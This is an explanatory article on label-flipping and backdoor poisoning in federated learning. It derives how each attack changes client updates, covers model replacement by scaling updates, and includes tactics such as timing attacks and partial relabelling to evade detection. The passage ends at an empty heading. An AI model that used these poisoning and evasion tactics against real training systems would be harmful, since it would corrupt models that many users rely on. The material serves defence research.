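# Label flipping and backdoor poisoning in federated learning, and why a defence against one often misses the other

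## Federated learning and the two kinds of poisoned client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. The standard example is a phone keyboard. Millions of users' messages would be excellent training data for a next-word predictor, but few users would agree to upload them. Instead, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own messages and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which averages the parameters from all the phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and small-business credit rating at WeBank among its uses.

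Federated learning keeps users' data from the server, so the server cannot check what anyone trained on. A participant who wants the shared model to make mistakes can poison it by training on doctored examples or altering the parameters directly, and the server will average the result in with everyone else's. Label flipping trains the model to confuse one class with another, while a backdoor trains it to misread only inputs that carry a mark chosen by the attacker. The common claim that a defence tuned to one of these attacks fails against the other is true only in some settings.

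### One round of training

The participating devices are the clients. Training proceeds in rounds, and in the scheme of McMahan and colleagues one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model, $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own examples. It works through them in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number for how wrong the model's predictions are. It may go over its data several times.
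3. Client $k$ sends the resulting model, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
4. The server combines these models into the next shared model, $w_{t+1}$.

The formula in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard one, FedAvg (federated averaging), weights each client by its number of training examples, $n_k$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients that trained in this round and $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them. Since the weights add up to one, the rule has an equivalent form in terms of what each client changed:

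$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

The difference $\Delta_k$ is the client's update.

FedAvg has no built-in defence. Suppose twenty clients have equally many examples, and nineteen send +0.01 for one model parameter while the twentieth sends −0.19. The average is zero, so one client has cancelled the other nineteen. But a malicious client that sends an update of ordinary size moves the model by only a twentieth of that update, so an attacker who wants more influence needs more clients or bigger updates.

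An update is a list of numbers, about eleven million of them in the *FL-Defender* experiments (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) that use a common image network called ResNet18. It contains no pictures or labels, and the server cannot ask for them because the purpose of federated learning is to keep them on the device. The numbers still carry some information about the data. For example, McMahan and colleagues mention a simple text model whose gradient would reveal exactly which words a user had typed.

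That leak can help a defence, but it is also a privacy problem. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, closes the leak by showing the server only the combined updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server can then neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to a client. Any defence that inspects clients one at a time needs the server to see their separate updates.

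### Clients whose data differ

How suspicious an unusual update is depends on how much honest clients differ from one another. In the IID (independent and identically distributed) case, the training examples are divided among clients uniformly at random, so each client's loss matches the overall loss in expectation. Real clients' data is rarely IID, because one owner photographs her dog and another photographs his car. McMahan and colleagues note that in the non-IID case, one client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

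Researchers often create non-IID clients from a standard dataset using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that sum to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a class mix for each client, $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ controls how alike the clients are. As $\alpha$ grows, each client's mix approaches the overall mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class. They applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients of 500 images each. Even without an attacker, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings.

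Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, describe a different recipe under the same name. For each class, it draws the share that each client receives. For example, five clients might receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the dogs. Unlike the recipe of Hsu and colleagues, this also gives clients different amounts of data, so two experiments with the same $\alpha$ are not necessarily the same test. Nguyen and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10,000 in the literature. In poisoning experiments, Zhang and colleagues use 0.5, and Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer use 1. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed $\alpha$ mostly changes the label proportions and leaves out the few very large clients and the irregular participation of real deployments, so training looks smoother in simulation than it would in use.

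### Dogs into cats, cars into planes

Suppose twenty clients train a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and two of them are malicious.

One poisoned client holds pictures of dogs. It changes all their labels to "cat", leaves the pixels unchanged, and then follows the server's training instructions exactly. This is label flipping. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) defines it in much the same way, as replacing the label of every example in the source class (here, dog) with the label of the target class (here, cat). The attacker hopes that the finished model will classify dogs as cats.

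The other malicious client takes some of its pictures of cars, paints a small white square in the corner of each, and relabels them as planes. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer ran an attack of this kind, with a three-by-three-pixel square at the bottom right. The square is the trigger and plane is the target class. The backdoor is the rule that the attacker wants the model to learn, that a white square means "plane". The client also trains on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that this mixture helps the model learn to distinguish inputs with the trigger from those without it.

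A trigger can also be a feature that real objects already have. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label purple cars, or cars with a racing stripe, as birds, so the backdoor works on unedited photographs. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the trigger is an attribute such as black sunglasses, which an image-editing model adds to the training pictures so that it looks like part of the scene.

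Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer remark that one might see a backdoor as a special case of label flipping, in which the label flips only when the pattern is present. That is fair as far as it goes, but it hides a difference in the opposition that each attack meets. Honest clients own dogs too, and in every round they train the model to call them dogs. No honest client owns a picture of a car with that white square in the corner, so none of them trains directly against the backdoor. (With purple cars, a few might.)

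### Tampering with the data or with the update

Both malicious clients so far have used data poisoning, which means they tampered only with their data and then followed the training procedure exactly. Tolpegin and colleagues restrict their attacker to data poisoning and observe that it requires no knowledge of the model, no change to the software and no expertise. Model poisoning means interfering with the training procedure or the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let their attacker choose the learning rate and number of passes, rewrite the parameters before submitting them, and change tactics from round to round.

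Model replacement is a well-known backdoor attack on federated learning. The attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update by a large factor so that the backdoor survives averaging. For example, if there are twenty equally weighted clients and the shared model has nearly converged, the other nineteen send updates close to zero, and a factor of twenty replaces the shared model with the attacker's. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, compared with 400 when they used poisoned data alone.

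Label flipping usually changes only a client's data, but a backdoor attack can also manipulate how the client trains or what it sends. Zhang and colleagues class BadNets, the original backdoor attack, as data poisoning because it only adds triggered examples to the training set. They class model replacement and most later backdoors as hybrid because these combine triggered examples with a manipulated training process or update. A defence that stops a backdoor with a hugely enlarged update may do little about one whose update is of normal size, so saying that a defence "works against backdoors" is incomplete without naming the kind its designers tested.

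Researchers disagree about whether single-shot or continuous backdoor attacks are more realistic. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls single-shot model replacement less realistic than malicious clients submitting backdoored updates over many rounds, because the single-shot attack assumes a stronger attacker. *FLIP* (2022) proposes a backdoor defence and tests it against both kinds of attack.

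The rest of the threat model is fairly standard. The server is honest, and the attacker controls neither the aggregation rule nor any honest client. He can see the shared model, because the server sends it to his clients for training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, call this grey-box knowledge and treat it as the general case. The assumed share of malicious clients varies widely. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer allow at most 20%, arguing that a larger share of a system like Gboard would mean compromising a huge number of phones. Tolpegin and colleagues go up to 50%, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues show that fewer than 1% can maintain a backdoor.

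### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Making a model classify dogs as cats, or marked cars as planes, is a targeted attack. The attacker wants particular mistakes and would rather leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to ruin the model's overall performance. Backdoors are always targeted, but label flipping can be used for either kind of attack, which causes some confusion.

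Zhang and colleagues list three ways to choose the false label. The attacker can draw it at random, reverse the numbering of the classes (label $l$ becomes $L - l - 1$ for $L$ classes, so that in CIFAR-10 planes, class 0, become trucks, class 9), or fix a target. They test the targeted version. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes label flipping as random relabelling and classes it as an untargeted attack, with the backdoor as the targeted one. A defence that survives random relabelling has kept the classifier from collapsing, but it may not protect a particular class from targeted flipping. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) reports that defences for untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones, which affect only a few inputs and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

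### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Source-class accuracy is the same share measured only on the source class, here dogs. The attack success rate for label flipping is the share of clean dog images that the model classifies as cats. For the backdoor, it is the share of test images with the white square that the model classifies as planes.

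Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer measured the dog-to-cat attack on FedAvg with twenty clients and IID data:

| | No attackers | 4 of 20 clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Source-class accuracy | 63.6% | 44.0% |
| Attack success rate | 15.6% | 33.6% |

The attack barely lowers clean accuracy, since dogs make up only a tenth of the test images. When Tolpegin and colleagues made 40% of the clients malicious, their model did not recognise a single dog, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

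The success rate in the table starts at 15.6% without an attack because dogs look similar to cats and the model already confuses them. Tolpegin and colleagues counted such errors in an unpoisoned model and found 200 dogs classified as cats, 56 cars as trucks and 16 planes as birds. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the success rate of label flipping would start at 20%, 5.6% or 1.6%, depending on which pair of classes the attacker picked.

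A backdoor starts from somewhere else, namely from how often an unattacked model takes a car with a small white square for a plane. That should be rare. (The choice of test images matters here. If the tester paints the square on pictures of every class, planes included, a perfect classifier already scores 10%, because a tenth of the pictures really are planes.)

The two attacks also differ in the highest success rates they reach. The label flipper has to counteract the dog images of all the honest clients, and it reached 33.6% with a fifth of the clients. On MNIST, an easier task of classifying handwritten digits, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer found that a backdoor reached about 100% against most of the methods they compared when four of twenty clients were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% with one malicious client in one round of model replacement.

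Suppose a defence lowers both success rates to 15%. It has completely stopped the dog-to-cat attack, because the model would make that error about as often with no attacker present. But about one in seven images marked with the white square is still classified as the attacker intended. Subtracting the no-attack rate from each figure helps (the 33.6% in the table becomes an effect of 18 points), but the two results still aren't directly comparable, because the honest clients' updates counteract one attack far more than the other.

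The server normally has none of these figures during training. It has no dog pictures of its own and no information that a white square is significant. It has only twenty updates, made up of millions of numbers. One update comes from a client whose training on dogs contradicted everyone else's, and another from a client that trained on ordinary pictures as the others did but added a rule of its own. Whether the server can detect either client depends on the trace each one leaves in those numbers.

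## How label flipping changes a client's update

A client that labels its dog pictures as cats runs the same training code as the other clients on the same kind of pictures, so anything unusual in its update comes from the wrong labels. Labels affect training only through the loss, which acts first on the output layer, the last layer of the classifier, with one neuron for each class. The effect of a flipped label is easiest to calculate there.

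### The error at an output neuron

For each picture, the lower layers of the network produce a list of numbers $a$, the activations, which summarise the picture's features. Output neuron $i$ multiplies them by its weights $w_i$ and adds its bias $b_i$ to get a score $o_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

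The label is a list $y$ with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. Only the term for the labelled class, $c$, is not zero, so

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to $o_i$. The first term gives −1 if $i$ is the labelled class and 0 if it isn't, which is just $-y_i$. The second term gives $e^{o_i} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is $p_i$. Therefore

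$$\delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

The error at a neuron is the model's probability for that class minus the 1 or 0 in the label. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, build their analysis of the attack on this result. By the chain rule, the error passes straight into the gradients of the neuron's own parameters:

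$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \delta_i\, a$$

Training moves each parameter against its gradient. So a negative error raises the neuron's score for similar pictures, and a positive error lowers it.

### One dog with two labels

Suppose the shared model has three classes and assigns a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for plane. An honest client labels the picture "dog" and a malicious client labels it "cat".

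| | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Plane neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Error with the label "dog" | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Error with the label "cat" | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The honest client raises the dog score a little and lowers the other two. The malicious client lowers the dog score and raises the cat score, and does both more forcefully, because the model was fairly sure of the answer that the false label contradicts. The angle between the two errors follows from their dot product:

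$$\cos\theta = \frac{(-0.3)(0.7) + (0.2)(-0.8) + (0.1)(0.1)}{0.374 \times 1.068} \approx -0.90, \qquad \theta \approx 154^\circ$$

Both clients multiply their errors by the same activations, so the gradients of the whole output layer for this picture are also 154 degrees apart.

The plane neuron has the same error in both cases. In fact, subtracting the honest error from the flipped one leaves (1, −1, 0), and this doesn't depend on the probabilities in the example, because $p$ cancels:

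$$(p - y_{\text{flipped}}) - (p - y_{\text{honest}}) = y_{\text{honest}} - y_{\text{flipped}}$$

Flipping a label raises the error at the source-class neuron by exactly 1 and lowers the error at the target-class neuron by exactly 1, however accurate the model is.

Every error in the same formula lies between −1 and 1, so an attacker who only changes labels can't make his gradient arbitrarily large, as he could by editing the update directly. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, assume a bound of this kind and prove that it holds for softmax regression, a classifier made of this output layer alone. They conclude that plain averaging can withstand label poisoning better than aggregation rules designed for arbitrary updates, if the honest clients' data differ enough.

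### Why a large model hides the signal

A real update combines the effects of thousands of images, and a client with IID data has mislabelled only about a tenth of them. Jebreel and colleagues measured how much of the contradiction remains in such an update. One client trained ResNet18, which has about eleven million parameters, on its share of CIFAR-10, then relabelled its cat images as dogs and trained again. The table compares the two updates.

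| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| The other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The updates point in broadly opposite directions at the two output neurons that the flipped labels act on directly, and the malicious update is nearly three times as long there. The contrast is weaker across all ten output neurons, because both versions of the client trained the other eight towards the same goal. A server that compared the lengths and directions of the updates over the whole model would find almost no difference.

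Jebreel and colleagues give three reasons for this. The error that reaches a lower layer is a weighted sum of the errors at all the neurons above it, so the contradiction between cat and dog gets mixed with everything else the client is learning. Early layers detect general features such as edges and textures, which the network needs regardless of the label. And most parameters in a deep network are redundant, so they add length to the update without adding information about the attack.

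However, the 0.41-degree figure may exaggerate the effect. The whole update is about 4,800 times as long as its output-layer part. ResNet18's output layer holds roughly 5,000 of the eleven million parameters, so the ratio would be nearer 46 if all the parameters moved by similar amounts. Jebreel and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have counted the running statistics that ResNet18 stores to normalise its activations. Those depend mainly on the pixels and would be almost identical in both runs, which would shrink the angle with or without an attack. This would not affect the angles in the output layer.

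Label flipping also shows up when many clients' updates are plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. With a small MNIST model of about 22,000 parameters and IID data, the 30 malicious updates out of 100 stood apart even when the plot used the whole update. With ResNet18, the 6 malicious updates out of 20 were indistinguishable from the rest until the plot was restricted to the output layer.

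Non-IID data makes label flipping harder to detect, even in the output layer. When Jebreel and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, honest clients' output layers differed so much that only the two affected neurons separated honest from malicious clients fairly clearly. In a more extreme test on MNIST, each client held a single digit, and four of the ten clients with sevens relabelled them as ones. Their updates were close to those of the honest clients that held real ones, because both groups were training the model to answer "one" to every picture they had. The malicious updates still lowered the "seven" neuron's output more strongly. The model gives a picture of a seven a high probability of being a seven, so the false label produces a large positive error at that neuron.

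### Why the signal persists

In ordinary training, errors shrink as the model improves. The same happens here for the eight classes that nobody has relabelled, but the errors at the source and target neurons can't vanish for all clients at once.

Let $q$ be the share of all the clients' dog pictures that are labelled "cat", and suppose the model can't tell which pictures those are. Ignoring the other classes, the model minimizes its average loss by giving every dog picture a probability of $1-q$ for dog and $q$ for cat. If $q$ is 0.2, the error on a dog picture (predicted probability minus label, for dog and then cat) is (−0.2, 0.2) for an honest client and (0.8, −0.8) for a malicious one. Weighted by the 80% and 20% of pictures they come from, these errors cancel, so the shared model stops changing. But each client's own error is still nonzero. The malicious error points in exactly the opposite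 direction to the honest one and is four times as long.

The disagreement lasts only as long as the honest clients have images of dogs. If they had none, the model would learn to label every dog a cat, the malicious clients' error would fall to zero, and nothing in the output layer would reveal them. Jebreel and colleagues tracked the gradients through training with 10% and 30% of clients malicious, on IID MNIST and on non-IID CIFAR-10. The gradients of the two affected neurons always stayed larger than the others, and the researchers built a clustering defence on this difference.

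### What governs the damage

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the harm. If an unpoisoned model gives a picture of a dog probability 0.6 of being a dog and 0.4 of being a cat, the attack changes these to $0.6(1-q)$ and $0.4 + 0.6q$. The classifier picks the most probable class, so it labels the picture a cat once $q$ passes one sixth. For a dog that the clean model recognises with probability 0.95, $q$ has to reach about 0.47. The model should therefore misclassify ambiguous pictures first, and clear ones only when the attackers are close to a majority.

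Tolpegin and colleagues carried out the classic measurements in 2020. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 50 clients, five of which trained in each of 200 rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. The server had no defence. Malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats, and source-class accuracy fell as follows:

| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
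| Loss of source-class accuracy (points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

The damage accelerates as the share of malicious clients grows, as the calculation suggests, but at the upper end it is worse than calculated. With 40% of clients malicious, the model should still have recognised the clearest dog images, but it missed those too. Sampling is probably part of the reason. When 20 of 50 clients are malicious and five are sampled each round, the attackers hold a majority in about three rounds out of ten.

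The choice of classes also matters. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports the intuition that flipping works better between classes with similar features, because the model can learn the false rule more easily, but Tolpegin and colleagues did not find that the classes an unpoisoned model often confuses were the most vulnerable. Relabelling planes as birds, which the clean model rarely confused, often reduced source-class accuracy more than relabelling dogs as cats. Part of the difference arose because the clean model already missed about 30% of dogs, so there was less accuracy to lose. With 40% malicious clients, accuracy fell by 69.2 points to zero for dogs and by 73 points for planes. But on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the most damaging flip was again not between the most easily confused classes.

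The timing of the attack mattered a great deal in these experiments. When Tolpegin and colleagues let malicious clients participate only before round 75, the model recovered quickly and ended up about as accurate as an unattacked model, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds. The error formula explains the recovery. If a poisoned model assigns the dog class a probability of only 0.2 on a dog image, an honest client's error at the dog neuron is −0.8, so its update corrects the mistake much more strongly than it would in a healthy model.

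Attacks that began at round 75 made source-class accuracy swing from one round to the next, depending on how many malicious clients the server selected. Accuracy could drop by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and rise by as much when their number fell again. This made the last round especially important, with final accuracy on dogs at 57.5% if at least one malicious client took part in it and 73.1% if none did. An attacker can exploit this by keeping their devices plugged in and online when honest users' phones are not. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, raising their chance of selection in the later rounds pushed the loss of source-class accuracy above 20 points.

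Finally, an attacker can relabel only some of his dogs. If all clients hold the same number of dogs, $q$ is the share of malicious clients multiplied by the share of dogs that each one relabels. So 20% of clients flipping half their dogs should do about as much harm as 10% flipping all of them, but in practice the split matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks and random forests, while holding the total share of flipped labels fixed. Some models were more robust to a few clients with many flipped labels, others to many clients with a few each. Tolpegin and colleagues left partial relabelling to future work. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, note that partial relabelling may let an attacker accept less damage in return for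 a lower chance of detection, but they don't quantify this trade-off.

Flipping more classes does more harm to the model as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues describe MNIST as highly sensitive to mislabelled clients, but Jebreel and colleagues found that plain FedAvg performed well on IID MNIST when attackers only relabelled sevens as ones. Rahman and colleagues had 40% of clients swap all their labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). FedAvg's accuracy on IID MNIST, averaged over all the rounds, was then 51.9%, while several defences kept accuracy above 97%. On IID CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy under the same attack was 47.2%, compared with about 70% for the best defences.

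### How many attackers are realistic

The severe results above all depend on attackers who control a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that nobody could control such a share of a large deployment. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would mean 250 million phones. Devices cost around $25 each to buy, and an attacker who hijacks other people's phones has to keep evading malware scanners. Someone with that access could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, and at 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software.

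Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks at those levels, with plain averaging and no defence. Their label flippers were stronger than those of Tolpegin and colleagues in two respects. Each malicious client trained on far more data than an honest client, all of it mislabelled. On the handwriting task FEMNIST, for example, it had 20,000 examples where an honest client had about 20. In one version of the attack, the client also gave each example the label that a stand-in model considered least likely, which makes the error at the falsely labelled neuron close to −1. With 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 points on a shopping dataset. They report the loss on FEMNIST as 2 points in one place and about 5 in another. When they limited each malicious client to at most 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client, the damage on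 FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 was negligible even with 1% of clients malicious.

The main reason is that the server samples only a few clients each round. In the FEMNIST test it picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.1% of the clients are malicious, or 34 in total, about 95% of rounds would include none of them, which gives the honest clients many rounds to undo the effects of the other 5%.

This objection to the alarming figures is strong but incomplete, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and measured overall accuracy. A loss of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 is minor if it is spread over ten classes, but if it all came from dogs, source-class accuracy would fall by 15 points. The sampling argument still applies to targeted flipping, as does the calculation above, in which a $q$ of 0.001 changes almost nothing. The table of dog-to-cat results also supports this, since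 one malicious client in 50, twenty times the supposed limit, caused no loss.

Some later experiments still assume higher shares of malicious clients. Peng and colleagues call the 0.1% setting restrictive and use 10%, and Rahman and colleagues use 40%. Whether those numbers are reasonable depends on the deployment. Peng and colleagues motivate their work with a spam filter trained across one large organisation, where hackers mark spam as legitimate. An attacker needs far fewer accounts there than on Gboard to reach the same share.

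The share of poisoned clients can be higher when the clients are institutions. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered systems of up to a hundred banks or hospitals, all of which train in every round. They found that bad data from a small percentage of the institutions' customers had no effect, and argued that an attack on an institution's own training software is unlikely because the participants are bound by contract and maintain their systems professionally. That argument is plausible for attacks by outsiders, but if one of ten hospitals mislabels its own records, whether from malice or carelessness, 10% of the clients are poisoned, and the server can't rely on sampling to leave that hospital out.

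## How a backdoor changes a client's update

Label flipping leaves a lasting trace in a client's updates because no model can classify the same dogs as both dogs and cats. A backdoor avoids this conflict because its false labels are all on images that carry the trigger, so one model can fit both the attacker's data and the honest clients' data. The size of the remaining trace depends mainly on how well the shared model has already learned the trigger.

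### A loss in two parts

Suppose a share $\beta$ of the malicious client's training images carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest are ordinary images with correct labels. The client's loss is then a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mal}} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}$$

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write the same objective as a plain sum over a clean dataset and a triggered one, so the number of examples in each sets the weights. The gradient splits in the same way:

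$$g_{\text{mal}} = (1-\beta)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,g_{\text{trig}}$$

The clean part points in the same direction as an honest client's gradient would. Subtracting $g_{\text{clean}}$ from the malicious client's gradient leaves $\beta\,(g_{\text{trig}} - g_{\text{clean}})$, which is the only difference between this client and an honest one with similar data. Attackers usually keep $\beta$, the share of triggered examples in a batch, well below a half. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 triggered images in each batch of 64 when the trigger was a feature of the scene, and 5 when it was a pattern of pixels.

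### The dog example with a trigger

For a picture of a dog, the shared model in the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for plane. The error at each output neuron is the probability minus the label. Relabelling every dog as a cat turned the gradient 154 degrees away from the honest one. Suppose the malicious client instead paints a white square on 20% of its dog pictures, labels those "cat", and leaves the other 80% unchanged.

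At first the model ignores the square and gives marked dogs the same probabilities as unmarked ones. The client's average error over its dogs is

$$0.8\,(-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.2\,(0.7,\ -0.8,\ 0.1) = (-0.10,\ 0.00,\ 0.10)$$

Later the model learns the trigger and gives marked dogs probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Their error shrinks to (0.05, −0.10, 0.05), and the average becomes (−0.23, 0.14, 0.09).

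| Client's treatment of its dogs | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Plane neuron | Angle from honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled "dog" | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0° |
| All labelled "cat" | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 154° |
| 20% marked and labelled "cat", trigger not yet learned | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 41° |
| 20% marked and labelled "cat", trigger learned | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 4° |

If a client relabelled a random 20% of its dogs as cats without marking them, its update would also start at 41 degrees. But the model would have nothing to distinguish those dogs from the others, so its error on the relabelled pictures would stay large. In the backdoor attack, the white square marks the relabelled pictures. As the model learns to classify dogs with the square as cats, the triggered part of the gradient shrinks and the client's update turns back towards the honest direction. A backdoor should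 therefore be easiest to detect while the model is still learning it.

These angles are based only on the errors at the output neurons, so they ignore changes in earlier layers, which may have to adapt to detect the square. Even in the output layer, they are exact only for the biases. A weight's gradient is the error multiplied by an activation, and the model can treat marked and unmarked dogs differently only if their activations differ. But this doesn't change the last figure much. If marked dogs activated completely different features from unmarked ones, but equally strongly, the angle for the output weights would be about 5 degrees instead of 4. A real update also adds up many gradients, some from early in the client's training, when the model had learned the trigger less well.

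### Label flipping with a condition

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, who view a backdoor as conditional label flipping, reach a similar conclusion without giving numbers. The shared model has learned mostly from honest clients, so early in training it classifies images correctly despite the trigger. The attackers have to counteract this strongly, so their gradients should stand out in both size and direction. But they also train on clean images of the source class, which produce gradients that move the same output neurons in the honest direction. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer therefore expected backdoors to be harder to detect than label flipping, even in the output layer.

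To check this, they plotted how far each of 20 updates to a ResNet18 model, 4 of them poisoned, lay from the centre of the group. With IID data, neither attack was visible in the update as a whole, but both were visible in features derived from the output layer. With non-IID data, the best of these features still separated the label flippers from the honest clients, but the backdoored updates were hard to tell apart from honest ones. The result fits the argument, but some of the difference may come from the classes, because the label flipping changed dogs to cats and the backdoor changed cars to planes.

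### Model replacement and the length of the update

So far the attacker has changed only his data. Model replacement, in which he also enlarges his update, leaves a much plainer trace. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server combines updates according to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

where $N$ is the number of clients in the whole system and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the shared model moves in each round. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $x$ and wants it to become the next shared model. Setting $w_{t+1} = x$ and solving for his own update gives

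$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{N}{\eta}(x - w_t) - \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(x - w_t)$$

The approximation holds best when the model has nearly converged, because the honest updates then mostly cancel one another. If $\eta$ is $N$ divided by the number of clients in the round, the server takes a plain average and the factor $N/\eta$ equals that number of clients, as in the earlier example with twenty. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a smaller learning rate than this. On CIFAR-10 they had 100 clients and $\eta = 1$, so the factor was 100 even though only ten clients trained in each round.

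In these 2018 experiments, the successful single-round attack did not reduce accuracy on the main task, while poisoning the data alone did not introduce the backdoor in a single round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients worked as well as controlling 20% of them and poisoning only their data.

But multiplying an update by 100 also makes it 100 times as long. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced a single-round attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. A limit on update length cut its success rate from 99.4% to zero. They mainly study attackers who instead send poisoned updates over many rounds.

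The length also depends on how far the backdoor departs from what a model learns from honest data. In a word-prediction test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word, using the same scaling factor each time. The update's length was 53.3 when the word was "delicious" and 89.5 when it was "palatable", which is about a tenth as common in their text. Planting several backdoors at once made the update longer still.

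Fenaux and colleagues use a single number for this kind of trace. Their $\delta$ is the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mal}}] \,\right\rVert_2$$

If all clients draw their clean data from the same distribution, one training step on the two-part loss with learning rate $r$ gives $\delta = r\beta\,\lVert g_{\text{trig}} - g_{\text{clean}} \rVert$. Fenaux and colleagues argue that a large $\delta$ makes a backdoor easier to detect or restrain, while a small $\delta$ makes it easier to remove by retraining the model on clean data. Their reasoning is plausible but informal. Also, $\delta$ measures how far apart two updates are, not where in the network they differ, so a backdoor and a flipped label could have the same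 $\delta$ but need different detectors.

### Similar updates and trigger neurons

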